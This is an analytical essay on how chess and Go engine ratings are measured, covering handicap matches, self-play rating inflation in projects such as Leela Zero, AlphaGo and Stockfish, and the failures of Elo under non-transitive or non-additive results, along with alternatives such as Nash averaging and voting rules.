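This skill differs from ordinary playing strength. More searching normally helps in even games, but it can make the bot worse when it plays at a handicap. Kaufman (2025) explained in the thread about the Benjamin match that a deep search rates every move as hopeless, so the engine stops setting problems for its opponent. The developers therefore limited the bot to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, about one second of thinking, and 800 at queen odds. After a poor first day against Benjamin, they raised the limit to 30,000 and the results improved, though that may have been luck.

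Training for odds had a large effect on results. Navara and Liang had almost the same FIDE rating, 2669 and 2687. With three minutes plus two seconds per move, Leela's general network scored 1½ out of 6 against Navara, and its odds network scored 8 out of 10 against Liang. These scores are equivalent to a rating 191 points below Navara's and 241 points above Liang's. That is only 16 games, and Navara had prepared unusually well. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that Navara had played through more than 250 of the bot's games and worked out simple rules, such as exchanging queens when possible.

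The matches at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds show a similar pattern. Komodo Dragon scored 7 out of 21 against its three grandmasters, and Leela's odds network scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman. The two results are about 400 Elo points apart, but on CCRL's lists for shuffled chess Dragon is only 95 points behind Stockfish. The developers did not publish even-game results for the odds network, but training on games at knight odds is unlikely to have made it 400 points stronger at normal chess.

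Kaufman's own estimates have risen even further. When Komodo's rating was about 3400, he suggested knight odds for a player with a FIDE rating of 2000, at 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. By the end of 2025, his figure for a similar time control was about 2700. That is a rise of about 700 points, while top engines have gained only a few hundred points on the rating lists since Komodo was at 3400.

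Human players can adapt too. Xiong had a losing score on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a forum member with a Lichess rating of 2082, drew five of his 14 blitz games at rook odds and lost the other nine. In several of the draws, he locked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth. His results alone would give the bot a rating of about 2350, far below the 2909 it got against the world's best players.

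### What handicaps add to engine lists

A master rated 2400 needs about an extra rook to score evenly against Leela in classical chess. This handicap makes sense to anyone who knows how the pieces move, unlike a rating of 3,650 on an engine list. The comparison uses a real human score and does not depend on an anchor or on adding up rating gaps between dozens of engines.

Even experts find it hard to guess the right handicap in advance. Smerdon recalled that about 75% of the predictions before his match, including many by grandmasters, were that Komodo would win.

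Overcoming a handicap also sets only a lower limit on the gap to humans, since better training may let an engine that is no stronger in ordinary games overcome a larger handicap. After Smerdon's win in 2020, Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Four years later, Leela beat Lenderman 15–3 at the same odds and time control.

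## Rating a program against its own earlier versions

Rating lists and handicap matches are too slow for a developer whose program learns from self-play, because training can produce a new version every few hours. The developer instead plays each new version against the most convenient opponent, the previous version, then converts the score into a rating gap and adds it to the older version's rating. This self-play rating is based only on games between versions of the same program, and it is usually too high.

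Suppose a program goes through ten updates, and each new version scores 64% against the one before, which converts to a gain of 100 points. Adding up the gains puts the final version 1,000 points above the original, so it should lose only about one game in 300 to the original. But when the developer plays the two against each other, the final version scores 91%, which converts to a lead of about 400 points, 600 fewer than the sum of the small matches.

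In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe an open version of AlphaZero for Go that they built at Facebook. They call self-play ratings "inflated" because a version's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against earlier versions.

### Luck that stays on the scale

When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, every new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%. Leela Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, used nearly the same rule. (Leela Zero plays Go. Leela Chess Zero, the "Leela" of the chess tournaments, is its offshoot.)

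A candidate exactly as strong as the current network should win about 200 of the 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* (chut, 2018), a user called jlt worked out the odds that such a candidate is promoted by luck. About one in 39 wins 220 games or more, and the odds fall to about one in 50 if the rule requires more than 220. A 55% score (220 wins) converts to 35 rating points, but some of the lucky candidates win by more, so on average they appear about 41 points stronger.

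The lucky 41 points stay in every later rating. The next candidate plays 400 new games, and its gap is added to a rating that already includes those points. Bad luck doesn't balance this out, because a candidate that scores poorly is rejected and never added to the scale.

The effect can be large even when training works. Suppose 90% of candidates are no stronger than the current network and 10% are 20 points stronger. About 2.6% of the first group and 21% of the second would pass, so roughly half of the promoted networks would be no stronger than the ones they replaced. The average promotion would add about 42 points to the program's rating but less than 10 to its real strength. In *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018), a user called Trevor G argued similarly that because most Leela Zero candidates failed the test, he expected far more than one in 20 of the promoted networks to be weaker than their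 predecessors.

Leela Chess Zero dropped the promotion rule and rated every new network. Random error can then raise or lower a rating, but the errors still accumulate. Borrmann simulated 100 networks, each about one point stronger than the last, with 450 test games per network. The self-play rating rose by about 100 points on average, but individual runs varied widely. Each comparison has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the sum of 100 comparisons has a standard deviation of about 127. Roughly one run in five would end below where it started, even though every network was an improvement.

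### Opponents with the same blind spots

Versions of one program also tend to make the same mistakes. In Go, a ladder is a forced sequence of moves that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn early to work out who will win it. Tian and colleagues tested their networks on 100 ladder positions. The networks learned ladders slowly, got worse at them when the training settings changed, and still made mistakes late in training. If both players misread the same ladder, neither can exploit the other's error, so games between versions will hardly reveal the weakness. Outside opponents are more likely to reveal it. In some games against professionals, the program's estimate of its own position dropped suddenly, and the researchers give ladders as an example of the weaknesses behind these drops. The professionals still lost all 20 games because they could not keep their advantage.

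A program can also learn specifically to beat its predecessor. Its training games come from its own recent play, so it gets plenty of practice against one style. If an update exploits a habit of the previous version, the next match between the two will show the full benefit, but the update may not help against other opponents. Leela Chess Zero's FAQ, *Where do I start?*, notes that a network could beat every other Leela network and still do worse than some of them against other engines.

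Tian and colleagues rated their networks with Nash averaging, which uses the results between all pairs of versions, as well as with a self-play rating. The Nash averaging rating fell between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, which suggests that the networks lost skill. The self-play rating did not show this decline.

In the discussion of engine ratings that De Billoëz started, Peter Berger describes a related problem in chess. When he plays the newest Stockfish or Leela against Crafty, a much weaker old engine, Crafty nearly always gets a draw within about ten games. Berger thinks the top engines would stop conceding those draws if their developers tested them against weak opponents more often. His tests are casual, but developers who rely on opponents of similar strength have little reason to improve their engines' play against much weaker ones.

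### Gaps that do not add, even without luck

Self-play ratings can be too high even if the developer plays millions of games and every version improves against all opponents. Suppose that 18% of games are coin tosses, for instance because they depend on a kind of position that no version understands. In the other 82%, the results follow the Elo formula exactly, with the same gap between each version and the next. If each version scores 64% against its predecessor overall, the ten updates look like this:

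| Versions compared | Score in each match | Total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each with the one before | 64.0% | 1,000 |
| Every second version | 75.1% | 958 |
| Every fifth version | 88.7% | 717 |
| First and last only | 90.9% | 400 |

The coin tosses hardly matter in a close match, where the weaker version would win many games anyway. In a lopsided match, the weaker version gets nearly all of its points from them, so the stronger version can never score more than 91%. The draw cap in chess produces the same table if the weaker engine can always draw 18% of the games.

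This also explains the second problem that Tian and colleagues describe. They calculated self-play ratings using networks taken every 25,000 training steps and again using networks taken every 50,000, and the closer spacing gave higher ratings. They attribute this to the curved shape of the rating formula. But the shape alone would not be enough, because if the results followed the formula exactly, the rating gaps between networks would add up to the same total at any spacing.

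### Leela Zero and the ELF network

Leela Zero's scale started at zero for random play. Its rating had passed 10,700 by May 2018, and a user in *How strong is leela zero actually?* later saw 15,000 on the project's website. These ratings can't be compared directly with AlphaGo Zero's published rating of about 5,000, which is on a different scale with different anchors.

The project also played its networks against ELF v0, a fixed network from Facebook's project. Each match gave ELF a rating on Leela Zero's scale. A user called Uberdude collected the results in the thread that chut started:

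| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's self-play rating | ELF's score | ELF's lead | ELF's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 375 | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 | 12,382 |

Between 4 May and 30 July, ELF's implied rating rose by 882 points although the network had not changed. One user, Vargo, pointed out that by the Elo formula, the July ELF should beat the May ELF in over 99% of games. Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points over the same period, so it gained only 232 points on ELF. Another user, Uberdude, concluded that Leela Zero's rating scale was inflated by a factor of about five, and proposed calling the unit "Leelo".

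The factor depends on the choice of matches. Ending the period a day earlier, on 29 July, gives 3.6 instead of 4.8, because the network tested on 30 July was one of the first with a new, larger design and did worse against ELF. The period up to 25 August gives 4.7. In November 2018 a mathematician in Borrmann's thread put the factor at about three. Luck in the ELF matches adds uncertainty. If each match had 400 games, the 232-point gain has a margin of error of about 80 points.

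About 29 promotions separate the networks of 4 May and 30 July, so each added on average about 38 points to the scale and about eight to the strength against ELF. That is close to the invented example in which half of the promotions were pure luck. It also fits the view of a user called moha that the excess came mainly from luck in the promotion matches. Another user believed that the Leela Zero networks shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit. The ELF results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the promotion rule guarantees at least 35 points per promotion whatever the cause.

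ELF was not a completely independent test of Leela Zero either. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, notes that Leela Zero at times trained on data from the stronger ELF networks. That may have helped it more against ELF than against other opponents. Leela Zero's progress was still real, since *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that it also improved against a fixed set of other opponents and against its own much older networks.

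### Leela Chess Zero against outside engines

Leela Chess Zero's FAQ says that its rating chart exaggerates gains compared with games against other engines. The chart sets the first network of each training run to zero, so ratings can't be compared even between the project's own runs. The project treats the rating only as a sign of the training run's "health".

To get more useful numbers, a tester called AlwaysHasIt played the networks against the traditional engines closest to them in strength. Most networks played 150 games, contenders for a new record played 300, and tournament entrants played 600. AlwaysHasIt's *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* gives the results as estimated CCRL ratings, next to the self-play ratings. Among the 42 networks from one training run that have both ratings, the average self-play rating rose by 200 points from the first six to the last six, while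 the average CCRL estimate rose by about 48.

The ratio is about four, similar to Leela Zero's. Lucky promotions cannot explain it, since Leela Chess Zero had dropped the promotion rule. Some of the difference may come from CCRL's rating program, which narrows gaps where draws are common.

The choice of outside engines also affects the rating. *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines* describes a test in which Leela's results against engines more than 300 points weaker implied a rating 185 points lower than its other results did, with a margin of 69. A network's rating could therefore change merely because the tester replaced some of its opponents with weaker ones.

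### How DeepMind fixed its scales

To rate AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind ran a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo at five seconds per move, and fixed the ratings of the oldest version and three outside programs at values from earlier work. It also included AlphaGo's matches against two professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because self-play bias would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high.

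A forum post in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* lists the ratings with the best-known result of each version:

| Version | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after three days | 4350 | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

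Direct matches support two of the steps. The 89–11 result converts to 363 points, slightly more than the 327 on the scale. The 100–0 result, which DeepMind (2017) also reports, doesn't convert to a finite gap. It would be unlikely if the true gap were much below 600, however, which is consistent with the 611 on the scale. These programs differed more from each other than successive networks in one training run do. For example, AlphaGo Master, unlike AlphaGo Zero, had started from human games.

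How far the program is above human players is much less certain. The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol link the lower part of the scale to human play, but the 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee come almost entirely from games between AlphaGo versions, since the outside programs were far weaker. With the best human players at about 3600, a rating of 5185 predicts that they would win about one game in 9,000, which nobody could check in even games. John Fairbairn, another user in the thread, called the gap "enormous" and wondered what it meant.

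To rate AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), DeepMind used Stockfish as the baseline player in chess, a program called Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes tournaments at one second per move between the baseline and AlphaZero networks from different stages of training, with the baseline's rating fixed at a publicly available value. The baseline sets the level of the scale and gives each network at least one opponent from outside its own training run. But a network that happened to do well against Stockfish would look strong in general, and in Go the baseline was another DeepMind program.

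*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later estimated the Go strength of a version of AlphaZero that searches only 800 positions per move, using Lee Sedol and two weaker open-source programs, Pachi and GnuGo, as outside reference points. The estimates ranged from 3174 to 3813 on the scale of human professionals, or from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above every human player. AlphaZero was 1,868 points stronger than the version of Pachi used. An outside opponent that almost never wins is of little help in measuring strength, and the researchers warn that a gap this large makes the exact value unreliable.

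### Stockfish against copies of itself

Kominek's 2023 experiment rated Stockfish 10 above 4000 and the stronger neural versions near 3600. It involved no training or promotions, so luck in promotion matches could not have affected the ratings. The experiment ranked the versions in the wrong order because, at high search budgets, each had played only copies of itself.

In January 2026, in the thread by De Billoëz, Kominek wrote from memory that the versions with the largest search budgets had played few opponents. A version with a small budget had played tens of thousands of games against many opponents. One that searched about four million positions per move had played copies with budgets from about 262,000 to 17 million. At the largest budget, 537 million, a version might have played only one match of 648 games, against a copy with half its budget.

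Kominek calls Stockfish 10's figure a "phony-rating". In the database he posted in 2026, which includes direct matches between versions, Stockfish 11 is rated 3809 at the largest budget instead of more than 4000. Stockfish 11 had played 6,480 games at that budget.

### Is "inflation" the right word?

Kominek objects to the word "inflation" and prefers "compression" and "dilation". Inflation in economics is usually a problem to fix, while he sees the changing width of rating scales as something to understand. De Billoëz had asked how Stockfish 17.1 could have a rating of almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and 3600 on its list for longer games, and suspected that at least one number was wrong. Kominek replied that both lists are accurate for their own games, and that engines are further apart in fast games.

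That is right for the two CCRL lists and largely right for his own experiment. Stockfish 10 did beat weaker copies of itself by the margins he measured, but it was a mistake to read the total as its strength against other versions.

Leela Zero's scale differs in that a lucky promotion adds points that would disappear if the same two networks played another 400 games. This is measurement error rather than a stretched scale. ELF's implied rating also rose by 882 points in three months although the network did not change, which is inflation in the ordinary sense.

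Kominek's other argument, that lists can't inflate if they calculate all ratings at once, works only if the games link the players in several ways. If every version has played only its predecessor, the best-fitting ratings are the sums of the rating differences between successive versions, so calculating them all at once gives the same ratings as calculating them one by one.

Pohl disagreed with Kominek in the same thread, writing that computer ratings always inflate and citing the SSDF's cuts to the Swedish list as evidence. But the SSDF made those cuts to match human ratings, so they show that its ratings were too high compared with human ones, not that the engines' ratings had drifted relative to each other.

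### Stockfish's announced gains

Stockfish's developers also announce each release's rating gain over an earlier version, most recently 46 points for version 18 and 44 for version 19. Stockfish 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many as it lost.

Stockfish 17.1 came out between versions 17 and 18 and had already gained up to 20 points over version 17. Subtracting these leaves about 26 points for the step from 17.1 to 18. On Pohl's list, a version from shortly before the release of 18 was 22 points ahead of 17.1, so the announced gain holds up well against outside opponents.

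One reason may be that the developers compare whole releases with each other. If they added up the estimated gains of all the small changes that passed their tests, the total would include the luck that helped each change pass. A match between two releases consists of new games, which that luck doesn't affect.

Stockfish's announced gain from two releases, 46 points, is as large as the gap between fourth and 39th place on CEGT's February 2026 list. Schüle listed Stockfish 18 fourth with 3612 and an engine called Tarnished 39th with 3566. Schüle also reported a rating of 3599 for Reckless 0.8.0 on the September 2025 list, only 13 points below Stockfish 18, with margins of error of 11 and 14 points.

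The gap between the same rivals is wider under other conditions. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a Stockfish version from 11 January 2026 played 3,000 games against a newer development version of Reckless. Reckless scored 43.1%, which puts Stockfish 48 points ahead. CEGT's longer games and different openings may compress the gaps at the top, so one can't predict Stockfish 19's CEGT rating by adding 44 points to version 18's. For that comparison, both versions have to play the same outside opponents under the same conditions.

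### Linking the versions better

A self-play scale becomes more reliable if the developer keeps using old versions as opponents. The mathematician in Borrmann's thread, who posts as MathAndreas, proposed that every new network play a reference network instead of its immediate predecessor. The testers would rate the reference network against outside engines and older reference networks, and replace it once the new networks had become much stronger. Errors would then accumulate only when the reference changes.

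Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) describes an even simpler arrangement for Stockfish, in which each new build plays 20,000 games against the same older release. This avoids long chains of comparisons between versions, but the opponent is still from the same engine family.

KataGo's versions are linked by a much denser set of games. Its public training project had played about 1.28 million rating games at one count, and these included new games between very old networks, according to *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*. KataGo's website still warns that the ratings "might still be mildly inflated" because KataGo networks play only each other. For the original paper, the developers used outside opponents, including ELF and roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from a long stretch of that project's history. KataGo also won three separate 400-game matches against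 ELF.

Outside opponents should cover a range of strengths. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 34 chess engines written by AI coding agents. For 15 of them, the agent had also written a program to estimate the engine's rating. Eleven of these estimates were 200 to 1,100 points too high. The other four were within 150 points of an external assessment, and two of those four used Stockfish at several strength settings, with at least 100 games at each. Few of the 34 engines supported self-play, so using outside opponents alone was not enough to prevent large errors.

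Fixed opponents eventually become too weak to measure an improving program. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which rates programs for the video game StarCraft II, freezes the ratings of its reference players and fits only the newcomer's. If the newcomer wins every game, the formula gives no finite rating, and the researchers have to add stronger reference players. But changing the pool can move the ratings of players that have stayed the same, as *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in preliminary experiments with board-game programs. This happened even though the researchers had fixed one program's rating at 1000, because fixing one rating sets the level of the scale but leaves the gaps between players free to change.

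The check that takes the least computation is to play distant versions in the chain directly against each other. In the invented example, adding up the ten steps gives a prediction that the original version will win about one game in a 400-game match against the final one. If the final version's true score is 91%, the original will win about 36.

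## Checking whether one number can rank the players

A match between the first and last versions in a chain tests one sum of rating gaps. With a full table of head-to-head scores, a tester can run the same test on any three players. Pohl's 16 engines form 120 pairings, and the Elo model has to account for all 120 scores with only 15 rating gaps. For some tables no set of ratings can do this, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out. (Bradley–Terry is the statisticians' name for the model behind the Elo formula.)

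Rating software gives no warning when game results contradict its model, so testers have to check for this themselves. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that a single best-fitting set of ratings exists even in that case, so the software always produces ratings.

### Two checks on a table of results

The simplest check is to subtract the score the ratings predict from the actual score in each pairing. Each pairing on Pohl's list has 1,000 games, so luck should rarely move a score by more than about two percentage points, and a difference of five points would need another explanation. CCRL's list is harder to check because its 562 programs form 157,641 pairings, which average only about five games each.

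The other check is to look for non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose each of these wins is 70–30. Every player then scores 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three average 50% and get the same rating. The formula therefore predicts 50% in every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. Playing more games would make the testers more confident in the equal ratings without reducing this error.

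Both problems show up if the tester converts the scores into rating gaps and adds them up around the triangle:

D(A over B) + D(B over C) + D(C over A) = 0

In the example, each gap is about 147 points, so the sum is about 440 instead of zero. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly only if this sum is zero for every three players.

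They also give a real example from Go with three programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions; another version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and an older program called Zen.

| Match | First player's actual score | Score predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% |

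Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches.

One can measure the problem in a whole pool by counting such triangles, which *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) calls circular triads. But luck also produces them. If three engines are equally strong and chance decides each match, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are circular triads. Sixteen equal engines would therefore have about 140 circular triads among their 560 groups of three. The count in a table is informative only when compared with the number expected from luck.

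### A clear order with gaps that don't add up

Ratings can also fail without any cycle. In this example, adapted from a family of cases in the paper by Bertrand and colleagues, each pair plays 100 games:

| | Points against A | Points against B | Points against C | Total | Elo rating, with A at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| B | 45 | – | 95 | 140 | 77 |
| C | 45 | 5 | – | 50 | −155 |

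A beats both opponents and B beats C, so the order is clear, but the rating gaps don't add up (non-additivity). A is 35 rating points above B and B is 512 above C, so A should score 96% against C, but it scores only 55%. Elo ranks B first because B scored the most game points, and predicts that B will score 61% against A, even though A beat B. Similarly, Stockfish lost no games in TCEC's season 10 but missed the final.

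The ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A and C never meet, the best fit puts A 35 points above B. If A and B never meet, it puts B 477 points above A, because B beat C by much more. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the gaps in a table don't add up, at least two schedules lead to different ratings, however many games the players complete.

Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games mostly go wrong in this way, and that cycles are less important. They give each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency c. The rating gap that determines the score between players i and j is then

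D = c(i) · c(j) · (s(i) − s(j))

If every player's consistency c is 1, this is ordinary Elo. A player with a high c reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while a low c pulls all of a player's results towards 50%. The example fits if A has a strength of 512 and a c of 0.068, B has a strength of 256 and a c of 2, and C has a strength of 0 and a c of 1. The strengths now put the players in the right order.

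The method can also describe cycles. In its general form, each player is a point (u, v) on a plane, and the gap between players i and j is u(i)·v(j) − v(i)·u(j). If all the points lie on one side of the origin, the players have a single order, where u/v measures strength and v measures consistency. If the points surround the origin, they form a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of results is a sum of such patterns, and that at most one of them gives an order. The largest pattern therefore shows whether the game is mainly ordered or mainly cyclic.

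The test used more than 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern was a single order of strength. Results from the video game StarCraft II appeared to fit a single order less well, even with more than 200 games per pair. This supports the view that chess players can mostly be ranked in a single order, but the evidence covers only people who play each other very often.

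### Leela's results against weaker engines

Leela's drop in rating against weaker opponents, mentioned earlier, is the clearest case of non-additivity among strong engines. Kai Laskos measured it in September 2018 by having Leela play 72 games against each of four groups of traditional engines, and posted the results in *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*. The third column below shows the score expected of Leela if its result against the strongest group gave its true rating.

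| Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Predicted score | Leela's implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3380 | 41.7% | – | 3322 |
| 3069 | 59.7% | 81% | 3137 |
| 2855 | 70.8% | 94% | 3009 |
| 2274 | 92.4% | 99.8% | 2707 |

Leela lost to the strongest group and beat the other three, so there is no cycle. Yet its implied rating dropped by more than 600 points from the first row to the last.

Branko Radovanovic, another forum member, compared Leela to an engine that crashes in a fifth of its games. Like the coin tosses in the self-play example, the crashes matter most against weak opponents. Laskos thought Leela's equivalent of a crash was a severe tactical blunder. Uri Blass suspected the endgame was also a problem, since Leela could evaluate a drawn position as completely winning.

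Laskos found that the results fit well if the 400 in the Elo formula is replaced by 1,000. With that change, the first three groups give ratings of 3234, 3240 and 3240. (His post gives figures about 100 points higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) He played the fourth group afterwards as a test, and it gives about 3356, with a margin of error of more than 300 points. Changing 400 to 1,000 for Leela alone is the same as giving it a consistency of 0.4 and every other engine a consistency of 1, so Leela fits the model of Bertrand and colleagues very well.

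This was an early Leela on a single consumer graphics card, and later versions may behave differently.

### The spinning top

If cycles are rare among the best players, testers at the top of the scale mainly have to worry about gaps that don't add up. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such cycles are rare in most games people enjoy. It represents all possible ways of playing a game as a spinning top, with strength as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. In the broad middle, many styles are about equally good, and each beats some of the others. Near the tip, few styles are viable, so skill decides nearly everything. The top also narrows at the bottom, where players are trying to lose.

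"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies of middling strength can form extremely long cycles. Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. The strategies in the proof are legal, but no sensible player would use them. Each uses its early moves on one half of the board to encode its identity, reads the opponent's code, and looks up in a fixed table which of them is supposed to win. Both then play to produce that result.

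Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether the top narrows in nine games, since the proof doesn't show that it does. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs. They then found the mix of players that no other player could beat on average, removed everyone in it as one "Nash cluster", and repeated this with the rest. In a game with a strict order, each cluster contains one player, while rock, paper and scissors would all be in the same cluster. The clusters were largest at middling strength in all the real games, but in Blotto, a game from game theory textbooks, they kept growing towards the top.

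Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They used two databases, from Lichess and an older chess server, which held more than a billion games, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games for each month. They grouped the players into narrow rating ranges, treated each range as one player, and averaged the results between every two ranges over both colours. Nash clusters were largest, and cycles of three most common, at ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is also where most players on the sites are. The researchers suggest that people get stuck there because they meet too many styles that beat their own.

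That explanation is speculative, because each rating range mixes thousands of people who play differently. A cycle between three ranges doesn't mean that three individual players would beat each other in a cycle. When two ranges had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the score from the Elo formula, which cannot produce a cycle. These gaps are probably most common at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so filling them in may have made the ends of the top look narrower than they are.

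Another problem with cycle counts is that the best players in any pool will be in relatively few cycles, even if the pool consists of beginners. To be in a cycle of three, a player must beat one opponent and lose to the other, so the number of cycles that include it can't be larger than its wins times its losses. In a pool of 101, a player that beats 50 opponents and loses to 50 could be in at most 2,500 cycles, and one that beats 95 and loses to five in at most 475. *JiangJun* (2023) reports that cycles in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, are most common among players who win 40 to 60% of their games, which is what we would expect from this arithmetic alone. Nash clusters are better evidence, since the Blotto result shows that the clusters don't have to shrink at the top.

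There is little evidence from above human level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go on a board with only nine points, and even there the strongest group contained more than one player. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes a ranking of 56 AlphaZero chess networks from a single training run. The method, *α-Rank* (2019), models a population that all use one network until a rival takes over, and ranks the networks by how much of the time each is in use. The top network was in use 39% of the time, and the next four shared 60%. A network from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. If one network had clearly beaten all the others, it should have been in use nearly all the time, so the leading networks were either too close to separate or part of a cycle. The ranking alone doesn't show which.

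Pohl's list would be a good place to look for cycles, since each pairing has enough games to tell real cycles from luck unless the engines are very close in strength.

### What copies do to everyone else's rating

When a table of results doesn't fit the Elo model, adding near-copies of one player changes the ratings of the others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three players. A scores 55% against B, B scores 52% against C, and A scores 90% against C. If all three play equally often, the best fit puts A 221 points above C, which predicts a score of 78%. With ten copies of B in the pool, A's lead over C drops to 98 points and the predicted score to 63%, although A still scores 90% in their actual games. A and C now have 20 pairings with copies of B and only one with each other, so their own match has little effect on the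 fit.

Adding copies of a player can also create a ranking where none exists. In the 70–30 cycle, all three players have equal ratings. A second C gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. B rises to 35 points above C and A falls to 35 below, so B is rated 70 points above A even though A beats B 70–30.

Engine lists contain many close relatives, such as successive versions of one program. An engine that does well against Stockfish's relatives gains rating points every time someone adds another one. Adding relatives would do no harm if rating gaps added up. TCEC reduces the problem in its own league by limiting related neural-network engines.

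### Alternatives to Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which keeps each player's rating and adds two or more numbers that describe which opponents suit it. For eight Go programs, including the three in the cycle above, this reduced the overall prediction error by more than half, and its predicted favourite was correct in all three matches of the cycle. But the extra numbers don't show who is better, and copies of a player still affect the ratings.

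Rating each player with more than one number also requires more games. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Elo model on eight sets of results, mostly from people playing games such as chess, Go and tennis. If the model is right, only the difference between two ratings matters, so knowing each rating separately shouldn't improve the predictions, but it did in all eight sets. Yet Elo and similar one-number systems usually predicted the next game at least as well as more flexible models, because most players had too few games to estimate the extra numbers reliably. The flexible models did best on the card game Hearthstone, where 27 competitors averaged more than 4,600 games each.

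Pohl's engines have 15,000 games each, which should be enough for flexible models to work better than Elo. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which the Elo model fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly. Engine testers therefore have more reason to try other models than federations that rate human players do.

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, prevents copies of a player from changing the ratings. It finds the mix of players that no one beats on average and rates everyone by their results against that mix. Ten copies of B share the weight that one B would have had. But if one player beats all the others, the mix consists of that player alone. On a list where Stockfish beats every other engine, each engine's rating would depend only on its games against Stockfish. A small change in the results can also make the ratings jump.

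The choice of weights can even change whether programs appear to be above human level. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, the human player tied for first place with the best programs. The method put its weight on the games that were hard for the programs.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting rules, which treat each test or game as a voter that ranks the players and then combine the votes. Under some rules, a player that beats every other one head to head always comes first, so A would come first in the example where B came first under Elo. Some rules also give the same result when copies are added. However, votes record who did better but not by how much, so an engine list based on them would lose its predicted scores.

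Ideally, a rule that names a definite winner would choose the player that beats everyone else whenever there is one, and would pick A from all the results if it picks A from each half of them. No such rule can guarantee both. Lanctot and colleagues favour a method called maximal lotteries, which satisfies both conditions but may return a set of probabilities instead of a winner. For three players in a 70–30 cycle, where none is strongest, it would give each a probability of one third.

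Newer work mostly extends these ideas. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) and *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) keep ratings from changing when copies of a player are added, in games with more than two players or where one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Chess is neither kind of game, so this extension matters little for it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) could be more useful to engine testers. It splits the results into an overall order and a cyclic part, and explains the cycles using known features of the players, which for engines could include the type of search or the source of the training data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reviews voting and game-theoretic methods alongside Elo, and reports that Elo is still widely used.

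The most practical choice for an engine list is probably to keep Elo and publish the full table of results next to it, along with the pairings whose results differ most from Elo's predictions. Readers who care about two particular engines can then look up their match.

### Weaknesses that no one in the pool can exploit

All these methods start from the same table, so none can reveal a weakness that no player in the pool exploits. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people beat OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, in ways its training had missed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs can beat these programs, even though KataGo easily beats amateurs.

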